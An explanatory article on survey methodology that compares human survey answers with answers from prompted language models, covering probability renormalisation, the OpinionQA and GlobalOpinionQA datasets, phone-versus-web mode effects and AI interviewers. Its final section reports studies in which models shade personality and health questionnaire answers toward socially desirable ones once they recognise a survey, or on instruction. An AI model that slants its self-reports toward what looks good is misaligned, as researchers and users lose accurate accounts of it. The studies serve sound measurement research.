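# Comparing survey answers from people and from prompted language models: differences of instrument and mode

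## What differs when the same survey question is put to a person and to a model?

Opinion surveys put the same questions to many people and count the answers. Polling organisations, universities and statistical offices have run them for decades and archived the question texts, the permitted answers and the share of respondents who chose each one. In the early 2020s, researchers began putting these questions to large language models as well. A language model is a program that predicts which token (a word or part of a word) comes next in a text. A base model is trained only to do this, while an instruction-tuned model, such as those behind chat assistants, is trained further to follow instructions. Because the archives already contain the human answers, a researcher can query a model and compare the two sets of percentages to see whose views the model's answers resemble.

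The question is the same for the person and the model, but very little else is. A respondent in Kenya hears it from an interviewer, while a respondent in Ohio reads it on a screen at home. The model receives a few lines of text ending in "Answer:". If the answers differ, it may be because the views differ or because the question was asked differently.

Survey methodologists distinguish between the *instrument* and the *mode*. The instrument is the questions as fielded, including the wording, the answer options, their order, and any "don't know" option. The mode is how the questions reach the respondent and how the answers are recorded, such as by phone interview, web form or text prompt. If a polling firm randomly assigns half its sample to phone and half to the web, with identical questions, a systematic gap between the halves is a *mode effect*. Such effects do occur among people on some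 topics. If the firm keeps to the phone but drops the "don't know" option, it has changed the instrument. The respondent is separate from both. A comparison of people with a model is meant to vary only the respondent, but it nearly always varies the mode too, and usually parts of the instrument.

### How a person arrives at an answer

In *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), the psychologists Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski give the best-known account of how people answer survey questions. They divide the process into four parts: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and choosing a response.

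Pew Research Center has asked people around the world which they would say is more important if they had to choose, a good democracy or a strong economy. A respondent first has to decide what "a good democracy" means, perhaps fair elections or honest courts. Some memories come to mind, such as the last election or the price of food. Few people have a ready answer, so most form one on the spot from what they recall. Finally, they match that judgement to one of the options offered, and may adjust it if someone is listening.

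The steps show where the instrument and the mode can affect an answer. Wording mainly affects how respondents understand the question, and earlier questions affect what comes to mind. The list of options and the presence of an interviewer mostly affect the last step. Respondents can also cut the work short, which survey researchers call satisficing. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2021) describes how staff check for this by looking for people who leave very many questions blank or always pick the first or last answer. In a wave with 5,109 respondents, they removed two.

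The procedure for getting an answer from a model does not require recall or judgement, so the resulting number is not evidence that anything like them took place.

### How a model's answer comes about

Much later work follows the approach that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this approach the de facto standard and divide it into two steps.

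The researcher first puts the question into a template. For the question above, the prompt would consist of the word "Question" and the question text, a line reading "A. A good democracy", a line reading "B. A strong economy", and a last line reading only "Answer:". The model then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability that an option's label, here "A" or "B", comes next is that option's *first-token probability*.

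In the second step the researcher keeps the probabilities of the labels, discards all the others, and rescales what remains so that it adds up to one. This is renormalisation. With two options, the reported share for A is

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" a probability of 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other tokens. The reported shares count only the two labels, so A gets 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 percent, and B gets 25 percent. Readers of the results see a three-to-one lean toward democracy but not that most of the probability lay on neither label.

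That 0.60 belongs to tokens such as "The", "I" or "Both", which would open a written reply. Some of those replies would settle on an option after a few words, and some would decline to choose. Renormalising means assuming that they would also have split 75 to 25. The overall split would have been 30 to 70 if they had all ended at B, and 90 to 10 if they had all ended at A. The figure of 75 percent is therefore compatible with a wide range of behaviour, which widens as the labels' share of the probability shrinks.

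Santurkar and colleagues found that, across their models, the answer options held at least 30 percent of the probability on average, and notably more in models trained on human feedback. They consider this reasonable and take it as a sign that the distributions are more than noise. But 30 percent is low, because the procedure then discards the other 70 percent, which is more than it discards in the example above.

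Templates can increase the share that goes to the option letters. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wrote the beginning of the reply themselves. It was an unfinished sentence about which option the answer would be if a choice were forced, and it ended with an opening bracket. A letter is by far the most natural continuation after an open bracket. The drawback is that the template, rather than the model, then determines that the question gets an answer.

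Commercial interfaces add a smaller distortion because they return only the most likely tokens. Santurkar and colleagues could see 100 tokens for OpenAI's models and 10 for AI21 Labs'; Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see five for OpenAI's. When an answer label is missing from the list, both teams assign it the smallest probability on the list or the total probability left over, whichever is less. Suppose the list gives 0.70 for "A" and 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 for words that are not labels. That leaves 0.04, so the missing label "B" is assigned 0.03. Its reported share is then about 4 percent, although the true value may be close to zero. Because the rule assigns an upper bound, it can only overstate the probability of a missing label.

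Alternatively, the researcher can have the model write a full reply many times and count how often it picks each option. This method keeps replies that begin with a word such as "The" and counts refusals, both of which are lost when first-token probabilities are rescaled to cover only the answer options. But a person or another program has to decide what each reply means, and written answers do not always agree with first-token answers.

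*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods of getting survey answers from a model. Three read token probabilities. Three force the output into a fixed format, which is either a valid option alone, reasoning followed by an option, or a probability for every option. The remaining two let the model write freely and then have the same model classify the text. The team generated 32 million simulated answers with ten models and scored how well they matched individual respondents' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With the model and the answer scale held constant, switching from first-token probabilities to the format that permits only a valid option raised the score by 0.24 for vote choice in Germany in 2017. For seven questions on social change in the United States, the gain was 0.015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

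Some of the German gain arose only because the token-based methods produced more invalid answers, which the team counted as wrong. Still, the method of recording a model's answer is part of the mode, and its effect can be large or very small depending on the survey.

### What the percentages count

When Durmus and colleagues put the democracy question to a model, "A strong economy" received 1.35 percent. Among human respondents, it received 41.2 percent in the United States, 48.67 percent in Turkey and 83.08 percent in Russia. The model's figure is the probability it assigned to that answer, while the other three are the shares of respondents who chose it.

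The American 41.2 percent is the share of respondents who chose the economy, with each person choosing once. Survey organisations often weight the responses, so that a person from a group the sample under-represents counts for more than one. The spread between the options reflects disagreement between individuals. The model's 1.35 percent is the probability that a single system assigns to one continuation of one prompt. Drawing a thousand answers from the model estimates that probability more precisely but does not add a second respondent.

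A survey doesn't record the human equivalent of a model's split between answers. To measure it, an interviewer would have to ask the same person the same question many times, erasing their memory of it each time, and note how often the answer changed. A population can split 50–50 even if everyone in it is certain of their answer, whereas a model's 50–50 split may mean that nothing in the text makes either option more likely, or that the model favours whichever option is labelled "A". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this label bias in every model they tested.

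Answers from people and from models also differ in their uncertainty. Pew Research Center gives a sampling error of plus or minus 2.1 percentage points for its April 2021 wave, so another random sample of that size would probably have given a similar result. A probability read directly from a model has no such sampling error. It changes with the template, the labels and the order of the options, and a conventional margin of error doesn't cover those changes.

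### Measuring the model, or simulating respondents

Researchers survey models for two purposes, and the same numbers can be good for one and useless for the other.

Some researchers want to know what the model itself expresses, so they give it the question alone. No answer counts as correct, and they use the human data to see where the model's answers fall among people's. Santurkar and colleagues take these answers to reflect the people who shaped the model, not opinions of the model's own.

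Others want to use a model as a stand-in for human respondents, which would be cheaper than fieldwork. They use a *persona prompt*, which asks the model to answer as a described person. Santurkar and colleagues tried three forms. In the first, the prompt includes an earlier survey question, such as one about party affiliation, with the answer filled in. In the second, a short free-text biography gives the same information. In the third, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. Researchers using a model for this purpose can judge its answers against those that such people actually gave.

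Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a given country would answer, which is strictly a request for a prediction about another person. When asked about sex between unmarried adults, about 31 percent of Russians called it morally unacceptable and 42.1 percent called it acceptable. With the Russian prompt, the model put 73.9 percent on "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent on "acceptable". As a forecast of the Russian distribution, 73.9 percent is far too high. It could also be read as confidence about what a typical Russian would say, in which case even a model with perfect information about the distribution might reasonably put nearly everything on the most common answer. The model is wrong on that reading too, since "acceptable" was the more common answer, but in general the prompt does not specify whether the model should predict the distribution or a typical person's answer.

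Ahnert and colleagues avoid some of this by simulating individuals. They build one persona for each real respondent, 4,270 for the 2016 American election survey, and then add up the answers. Each percentage is then a share of personas, which is closer to a poll result, although one model supplies every answer.

### Two datasets and where their human answers came from

Two datasets from 2023 established most of these habits. The models in them are long obsolete, but researchers still use the designs.

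Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 polls that Pew fielded between 2017 and 2021, and ran nine models on it. They score how well a model matches people by how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. On a four-point scale, if all the people choose the first answer and the model puts all its probability on the second, the distance is 1 out of a possible 3, so the score is 0.67. If the model puts all its probability on the fourth answer, the score is 0. On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

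GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, has 2,556 questions: 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. The team compared one Anthropic model's answers with each country's average answers, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the options. With a plain prompt, the model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The team warns that these surveys were not designed for language models and have limited validity for this purpose.

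Both datasets take their questions from reputable surveys, but the human answers were collected in different ways. OpinionQA uses Pew's American Trends Panel, whose members filled in web forms by themselves. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2018) describes this procedure for the earlier period, and the 2021 document describes it again. Both state that Pew supplies a tablet to members without internet access at home. Santurkar and colleagues also mention the phone as an option for these households, but neither Pew document does. Anyone who extends OpinionQA with newer polls should check how the answers were collected, because members can now also answer by phone with an interviewer, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the panel.

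Interviewers collected most of the human answers in GlobalOpinionQA. Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* reports that about two-thirds of Pew's international surveys have historically been face-to-face. Phone interviews were mostly in North America, Western Europe and parts of Asia, though interviewers used only the phone during the Covid-19 pandemic. Pew's *Methodology* (2019) confirms the mix of face-to-face and phone interviews for that year's spring survey. The exceptions are the United States and Australia, where Pew's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) reports panels that use several modes.

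According to its documentation, the seventh wave of the World Values Survey mainly used face-to-face interviews, but Canada and the Netherlands used web surveys, Australia used web and postal surveys, and the United States used web and phone surveys.

Survey mode therefore varies by country. For the World Values Survey questions, the three countries that Durmus and colleagues list first among those closest to the model all collected at least some answers without an interviewer. This is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, because those questions make up only about a seventh of the dataset, and South American countries, where interviewers asked the questions, also score high. But a ranking of countries by similarity to a model partly reflects differences in survey mode, to an unknown extent.

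Santurkar and colleagues also edited the survey questions before giving them to the model. They rewrote questions that referred back to earlier ones, dropped those whose wording depended on a previous answer, and split lists of items into separate questions. These edits are small and sensible, but they remove the context in which people answered the questions.

The GlobalOpinionQA question on unmarried sex names three answers: acceptable, unacceptable, or not a moral issue. The list given to the model has a fourth, "Depends on the situation", which looks like a code for respondents who volunteer that answer. Under the plain prompt, the model put 67.3 percent on this fourth option, so its most popular answer may be one that people were never offered.

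The table sets out the remaining differences for the plain prompts, without personas.

| | People in OpinionQA | People in GlobalOpinionQA | Models in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Web form | Mostly face to face or phone; web or post in some countries | Text prompt |
| Audience | No interviewer | An interviewer in most countries | No interviewer; Durmus and colleagues imitate a chat with a user |
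| Memory between questions | One poll, typically about 100 questions | One interview with many questions | None; each question arrives alone |
| Option labels | The answer's own words | The answer's own words, usually spoken | Letters, whose probabilities become the result |
| Right to skip | Can leave a question blank | Can refuse or say "don't know" | OpinionQA analyses the refusal letter separately; GlobalOpinionQA lists "DK/Refused" as an option on many questions |
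| Sampling unit | A person, with a weight | A person, averaged within a country | One model's probability for each label |

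## How much do people's answers depend on whether an interviewer asks?

Most of the people whose answers appear in GlobalOpinionQA were interviewed, while those in OpinionQA filled out web forms. If an interviewer's presence changes what people answer, models are being compared to different standards in the two datasets. In the summer of 2014, Pew tested whether interviewers have this effect, using the panel that later supplied OpinionQA's answers.

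### The 2014 experiment

Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* describes an experiment in which staff randomly assigned panel members who normally answered online to a web form or a telephone interviewer. Of the 3,003 people who took part, 1,509 answered on the web and 1,494 by phone. Both groups answered 60 questions on politics, religion, health, money and daily life, and staff weighted each group separately to match the American public.

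The phone and web results differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points per question. The median difference was 5 points, and the range was 0 to 18. Eight questions had differences of at least 10 points.

The average somewhat overstates the typical mode effect. For each question, Pew used the gap on one commonly reported answer unless another answer had a larger gap, in which case it used the largest. Chance also adds to the gaps. On an evenly divided question, two random groups of this size would differ by about 1.5 points even if the mode had no effect, and by more after weighting. But chance can't explain gaps of 14 or 18 points.

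The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Answer | Phone | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with family life | 62 | 44 |
| Very satisfied with social life | 43 | 29 |
| Gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination | 62 | 48 |
| Hispanics face a lot of discrimination | 54 | 42 |
| Blacks face a lot of discrimination, all respondents | 54 | 44 |
| The same, white respondents | 50 | 37 |
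| The same, black respondents | 71 | 86 |
| Very unfavorable view of Hillary Clinton, Republicans and leaners | 36 | 53 |
| Not enough money for food at some point in the past year | 20 | 28 |
| Anti-terrorism policies restrict civil liberties too much | 50 | 51 |
| Volunteered in the past year | 61 | 58 |
| Attends religious services at least weekly | 32 | 31 |

The last three rows show no significant difference, and neither do many other questions. People gave much the same answers in both modes about their religious affiliation, whether they owned a passport, and whether they had exercised or called a friend the day before. It is hard to predict from the topic alone which questions will be affected. Answers about satisfaction with family life differed by 18 points, but answers about personal happiness did not differ significantly. Three of the questions about discrimination had large gaps,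 but the one about women had none.

The rows by race show that white respondents were more likely to report a lot of discrimination against blacks when they spoke to an interviewer than on the web, while black respondents were less likely to. The gap between the two groups was 21 points by phone and 49 points on the web. A persona-prompted model that reproduced the phone gap perfectly would therefore appear to badly understate the racial divide if a researcher checked it against the web answers.

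Similarly, 23 percent of non-white respondents and 21 percent of white respondents said by phone that cost had kept them from seeing a doctor, compared with 40 and 22 percent on the web. From the phone survey alone, a reader would think that the two groups had about equal access to care.

### Why an interviewer changes the answer

The explanation with the most support is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Telling a stranger that you are unhappy with your family or that you ran out of money for food is unpleasant, and people filling in a web form don't have to do it. Pew Research Center counts four questions on personal matters such as health and money among the 21 with gaps of at least 7 points, and people gave more positive answers to all four by phone.

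The political ratings need a slightly different explanation, because disliking a politician isn't shameful. Pew points to research suggesting that people avoid answers that could make the conversation awkward. A Republican who doesn't know the interviewer's politics may soften a harsh view of Hillary Clinton. Pew suggests that black respondents may likewise have played down discrimination to keep up rapport with the interviewer. That is plausible, but more Hispanic respondents reported a lot of discrimination against Hispanics by phone (61 percent) than on the web (41 percent). Anyone who explains both results by rapport would have to say why it had opposite effects on the two groups.

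An interviewer also affects how quickly people answer. Phone respondents may hurry to avoid keeping the interviewer waiting, while web respondents can think for as long as they like or click through without thinking. On two factual questions, web respondents took 7 to 8 seconds longer than phone respondents but did not do better on both, so the extra time helped little. When asked how many times they had seen a doctor that year, both groups gave nearly the same numbers, but 15 percent of phone respondents and 7 percent of web respondents said they had estimated from a general impression.

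The order of the options, rather than haste, might explain that last difference. "A general impression" was the last of four options, and people who hear a list remember its end best, so they tend to favour the last options (*recency*). People who read a list usually start at the top and may stop at the first acceptable answer, which favours the early options (*primacy*). The same list can therefore shift listeners' and readers' answers in opposite directions. If 50 percent of people truly prefer the last of several options, and each tendency shifts 3 percent of respondents, the result would be 53 percent in a phone survey and 47 percent in a web survey.

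Pew found little sign overall that hurrying or the order of the answer options affected its results. This may be because the questions were short, well tested and written for the telephone, and the panel members had practice answering surveys. The effects could be larger with longer lists of options.

### An option that only one group could see

For the ratings of politicians, the groups differed in instrument as well as mode, although only the mode was supposed to differ. The web form had a button labelled "Never heard of/Not sure", while phone interviewers accepted such an answer if a respondent volunteered it but did not offer it. This made no difference for well-known figures such as Clinton, but it did affect the share of respondents who gave no rating of the two Senate leaders. That share was 44 percent on the web and 38 percent by phone for Mitch McConnell, and 40 and 31 percent for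 Harry Reid.

Pew Research Center attributes these gaps to the button. A reader who saw only the two columns would probably infer that people feel freer to admit ignorance online.

The button also makes another difference look smaller. The share with a very unfavorable view of McConnell was 14 percent by phone and 19 percent on the web, a gap of 5 points. But only 56 percent of web respondents rated him, compared with 62 percent of phone respondents. Among those who did, the shares were 34 percent on the web (19/56) and 23 percent by phone (14/62), a gap of 11 points. The larger gap isn't a clean measure of the mode effect either, because the people who chose the button may be those with the mildest opinions. Both groups would need the same options to show how much of the difference comes from the interviewer.

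The same thing happens in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American opinion by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When the GSS asks about the ideal number of children, the web form displays the option "As many as you want". Interviewers record that answer only when a respondent volunteers it, according to NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS*. Like the web respondents, models tested on GlobalOpinionQA may have been shown the option "Depends on the situation" rather than having to volunteer it.

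### Which answers are closer to the truth?

A gap between phone and web answers shows which group answered more accurately only if the true answers are known from another source. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form. They asked the graduates about their studies, including embarrassing matters such as failed classes and academic probation, and compared the answers with administrative records.

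Graduates who had failed a class were more likely to deny it to an interviewer than on a web form. Records show who failed, so the difference can't be explained by different kinds of people answering in each mode. This is strong evidence that people are more truthful about embarrassing facts on a web form than with an interviewer.

It is less clear how far this extends to opinions. No record exists of how much discrimination a person really thinks gays and lesbians face, so Pew does not say which of its two sets of answers is accurate. The web answers on family life are arguably more candid, because admitting dissatisfaction is like admitting to having failed a class. That analogy is much weaker for a foreign policy question.

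People don't always give more favourable answers face to face than by phone, either. *Investigating Mode Effects in Interviewer Variances Using Two Representative Multi-mode Surveys* (Yu and Elliott, 2024) analyses an experiment in Jordan that randomly assigned people to a face-to-face or telephone interview. Face to face, only 36 percent said they trusted the government, compared with 53 percent by phone. Yu and Elliott suggest that the less favourable answers could be more honest, because Jordan is an authoritarian state. Perhaps people were warier of a caller they couldn't see. Each mode also used different interviewers, which could have contributed to the gap. Both modes count as "interviewer-administered", yet their results differed by 17 or 18 points, as much as the largest phone–web gap in the American experiment. Views of the United States, a less sensitive subject in Jordan, differed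 by only 2 points.

### Have more recent experiments found the same?

The 2014 study covers one country and one panel. *Mode effects on survey item measurement* (2026), a much wider review, collects 4,113 estimates of mode effects from 90 experiments published between 1967 and 2024. Most effects are below 0.2 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. Larger effects are more common for sensitive questions, and when the modes differ in whether an interviewer is involved or whether people hear or read the questions.

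Researchers conventionally call 0.2 SD small, but it isn't small in a comparison of people with models. On a yes/no question with an even split, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 0.2 SD is 10 points. The median gap of 5 points in the 2014 experiment is about 0.1 SD by the same conversion.

In England, researchers randomly assigned adults aged 20 to 40 to a web form, a video interview or an in-person interview, and 1,692 took part. *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement* (Wright, Tomova and colleagues, 2026) reports differences larger than 0.2 SD in 8 of 111 comparisons. Seven of the eight were between web and in-person answers. The largest difference was in life satisfaction, which was 0.27 SD lower on the web. Video and in-person answers were much closer to each other, which agrees with the earlier American study *A randomized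 experiment evaluating survey mode effects for video interviewing* (2022).

Some of the English results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the social desirability account. In the in-person interviews, respondents entered their answers to several sensitive questions on a computer, so the interviewer never heard them. Wright and colleagues still found differences between in-person and web answers to these questions, including those about anxiety and depression. The interviewer's presence in the room may be enough to change people's answers. They also found a difference of more than 0.2 SD for trust in other people, whereas the American experiment had found none between phone and web.

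Survey mode changed the associations between answers less than it changed the answers themselves. When Wright and colleagues adjusted two large British surveys to look as if everyone had answered online, the associations between variables changed by 0.004 SD on average. This is reassuring for researchers checking whether a model reproduces, say, the link between income and life satisfaction. But the test was lenient, because around 80 to 90 percent of respondents had already answered online.

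The GSS had interviewed people mostly face to face since 1972. In 2022, NORC randomly assigned households to be offered either an in-person interview first, with a web form for those who didn't respond, or the web form first, with in-person follow-up for some. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups on 614 answer categories from 177 questions. Among people who responded in the mode they were offered first, 30 percent of the categories differed significantly between the groups. When follow-up responses were included, fewer than 4 percent did, no more than would be expected by chance.

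The mode effects had not necessarily gone away. After the follow-up, 60 percent of one sample and 28 percent of the other had answered on the web. If answering on the web shifted a result by 10 points, the two samples would differ by only about 3, since each contains many people from both modes. The 30 percent figure may overstate the mode effects, because it also includes differences in who responds. Web respondents were more often white, married and college-educated, and weighting may not remove all the effects of those differences.

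NORC flagged 23 of 163 variables as likely to be sensitive to mode but warned against calling the differences true mode effects. Web respondents expressed less confidence in some institutions and gave more extreme answers on several spending questions. They were also more likely to report voting, although social desirability bias would normally be expected to make people claim this more often to an interviewer. Differences in who answered online could explain the higher reported voting.

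The change of mode can mislead someone comparing a model with GSS results from several years. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* reports that in 2022 and 2024, interview results were closer than web results to those from 2016–2018 on 70 percent of 143 attitude questions. The earlier rounds relied mainly on face-to-face interviews, so being close to them is a sign of continuity rather than accuracy. But if a model seems to lag behind public opinion, it might differ from recent results only because the survey moved to the web.

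### When the interviewer is a language model

Researchers have also begun using language models to administer surveys to people, by voice or text chat. This is another mode for human respondents, and it's unclear whether people treat it more like an interviewer or a form.

Older automated phone surveys play recorded questions and take answers from the keypad. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that this often requires new wording ("Press one"), whereas an AI interviewer can read the original question aloud and repeat it on request. Three of the four authors work for an AI interviewing company. Respondents still have to listen to the options, so recency remains a concern, and people tend to round numbers more when they speak than when they type. The review also cites Rhim and colleagues, who found that more conversational chatbots got people to disclose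 more but slightly increased social desirability bias. Making the interviewer more conversational may therefore bring back some of the social pressure that automation was meant to remove.

In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents reported being at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one on subjects such as personal finances and crime. Their reported comfort doesn't establish that they answered more truthfully.

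Other studies concern open-ended interviews. For *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to text chats with either a trained human or an AI interviewer and told them which they had. Answers to both interviewers averaged 4.9 for relevance and did not differ significantly in specificity. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports longer, more conversational answers by voice than by text, but the two versions used different models and interfaces, so speech may not be the cause.

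An AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions could also change the opinions it records. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from Ohio State's Democracy Institute, reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to chat with an AI about immigration and tariffs or to take a standard survey. The chatbot, which could ask up to three follow-up questions, obtained more information but, as the title suggests, may also have changed people's views. That would fit Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski's account of how people answer surveys, since every follow-up brings more considerations to mind.

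These studies mostly measure comfort, length and quality. None compares answers to the same closed questions across a human interviewer, an AI interviewer and a web form, so they give no figure comparable to the 5.5-point average difference. Until someone runs that experiment, percentages from AI interviews shouldn't be used in place of phone or web results.

### How large must a gap between people and a model be?

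In 2014, 62 percent of Americans surveyed by phone said gays and lesbians face "a lot" of discrimination, compared with 48 percent of those surveyed on the web. Suppose Model A puts 60 percent on that answer and Model B puts 50 percent. Model A is closer to the American public if the phone figure is used, but Model B is closer if the web figure is used.

The model's apparent political leaning changes even more. By phone, 77 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans answered "a lot", so a model at 60 percent is halfway between the parties. On the web, the shares were 62 and 33 percent. The same model, still at 60 percent, is now 2 points from the Democrats and 27 from the Republicans, and the researcher would report that it has a liberal slant.

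A close match can therefore be an accident. In this example, the model is 12 points above the people who answered alone. Talking to an interviewer raised the human figure by 14 points, so the model is only 2 points below the people who were interviewed.

Differences between survey modes among people give a rough scale for judging gaps between people and models. On an ordinary question, a gap of around 5 points is no larger than the one Pew Research Center found when it changed the mode and kept the population the same. On questions about personal life, discrimination or disliked politicians, even 10 to 18 points could come from the interviewer. The usual margin of sampling error doesn't include these mode effects. The 40-point difference between Durmus and colleagues' model and Americans on democracy and the economy was more than twice the largest mode difference in the 2014 experiment. An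 interviewer is very unlikely to account for it, though the prompt format still might.

Averaging over many questions reduces mode bias only if the mode effects point in different directions. On some topics they point in the same direction. For example, web respondents were more likely to choose "very unfavorable" for all six politicians they rated. Averaging a model's distance from the public over those six ratings would keep the bias, and the larger number of questions would make the result look more reliable than it is.

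## Do models shade their answers toward what looks good?

People report more satisfaction with family life to an interviewer than on a web form, probably because they care what the interviewer thinks of them. A model has no reputation to protect with an interviewer, but its answers could still lean toward what people approve of because of the prompt or how developers trained it.

Models learn from text written by people, who describe themselves differently in a job application than in a diary. A prompt that resembles an assessment could therefore make flattering answers more probable. This would be the closest counterpart to a mode effect in human surveys, since the answers would change with the apparent audience.

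A lean that comes from training would depend on the people who rated the model's replies, not on who the prompt implies is listening. Developers usually finish a chat model by having people compare or rate its replies, then adjusting the model to make highly rated replies more likely. If raters prefer a calm, friendly and conscientious assistant, the model may give calm, friendly and conscientious answers to any audience.

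A researcher who wants to compare a model with web respondents needs to know whether the model's answers change with the apparent audience or reflect a fixed tendency to give agreeable answers. If they change with the audience, some wording of the prompt might have the same effect as a private form, but no description of the survey setting will remove a fixed tendency.

### Personality items in batches

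Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, reported in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Respondents rate each item on a five-point scale. Most people consider it desirable to score low on neuroticism (a tendency toward negative feelings and stress) and high on the other four.

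The team gave models the items in batches of different sizes, such as one or 20, and the models returned a number for each item. Each batch was given in a new session, so nothing carried over between batches. If a model's answer depended only on the content of the item, batch size would make no difference.

When the team increased the batch size from 1 to 20 items, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its agreeableness score from 3.64 to 4.41, while its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift over the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 SD of people's scores, which would move an average person to about the 88th percentile. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, says that effects this large never occur in humans. Most mode effects among people are indeed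 below 0.2 SD, though those experiments change who asks the questions, not how many are visible at once.

Llama 3 shifted by 0.98 SD and GPT-4 by 1.06 SD between batches of 1 and 10, a smaller gap than the one between their headline figures. Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.62 SD, GPT-3.5 by 0.48, Claude 3 Haiku by 0.29 and Llama 2 by 0.18. Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models show more of the bias.

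Paraphrasing the items left the effect about the same, so the models were probably not just reproducing memorised answers to familiar wording. Neither shuffling the items nor changing the randomness of the output made much difference.

Only reverse-coding reduced GPT-4's shift. When the team used negations to reword the items so that agreement always indicated less of the trait, the shift was 0.54 SD, compared with 1.15 SD when every item was worded positively. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, could explain about half of the effect, but it should largely cancel out in the standard questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds of item, and the shift there was no smaller (1.22 SD). The negated wording may have reduced the effect for some other reason.

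Two further results bear on the cause. When the team showed the models five items and asked where the items came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. When the prompt stated that the item belonged to a Big Five personality survey, GPT-4's answers moved toward the desirable end even with one item per session, by about as much as when it was shown five items together.

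### Health questionnaires

Health screening is a harder test because the undesirable answers reveal symptoms and habits that people do hide. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) told four models to answer as a random member of the public. He gave them the items of each questionnaire in separate calls, then all together, with 100 runs of each kind.

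The table gives the average total score from single items, followed by the score from the whole questionnaire. Higher scores are worse on the first three questionnaires and better on the last. The final column gives averages from published population surveys.

| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety, maximum 21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
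| PHQ-9 (depression, maximum 27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
| AUDIT (drinking, hazardous from 8) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC (healthy lifestyle, maximum 100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 cases, the whole questionnaire produced significantly more desirable answers. In the two exceptions, both about alcohol, GPT-4o's answers hardly changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. The 14 shifts range from 0.7 to 3.4 human SDs. O'Malley also reports Cohen's d, which divides a shift by the spread between runs and reaches 8.6. It is this high partly because a model gives almost the same answers on every run, and it is little help in judging how the shift would compare with one among people.

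All 14 shifts toward desirable answers were also toward the human average (last column), so there may be another explanation for them. When given one item at a time, the models described a random member of the public as moderately to severely anxious and depressed, which is badly wrong. When given the whole questionnaire, they still reported roughly two to four times the average human score for both, so it would be odd to say they were hiding symptoms. Perhaps an isolated question about feeling nervous makes it more likely that the text is about a nervous person, while the full list looks like a form a clinic gives to everyone.

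O'Malley treats the human averages only as rough reference points, because they come from particular national samples and the prompt specified no age or sex. People's scores may also be too low. An experiment that asks for a typical person's answers can't separate a tendency to give answers that look good from a tendency to give typical ones when both shift the answers in the same direction.

### Newer models, told to make a good impression

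The models in these two studies are several generations old. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine later models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered Big Five items as 50 invented people with known personalities, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression.

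On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction significantly shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models. The team describes these shifts as similar in size to those of people told to fake a good result, but the human figures come from a meta-analysis of studies that used different questionnaires and scoring methods. When the models instead had to compare two almost equally desirable statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

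The instructed-faking experiment shows that newer models can tell flattering answers from unflattering ones and give the flattering ones on request. It doesn't test the stronger claim by Salecha and colleagues that models give flattering answers unasked once a few items reveal that they are taking a survey.

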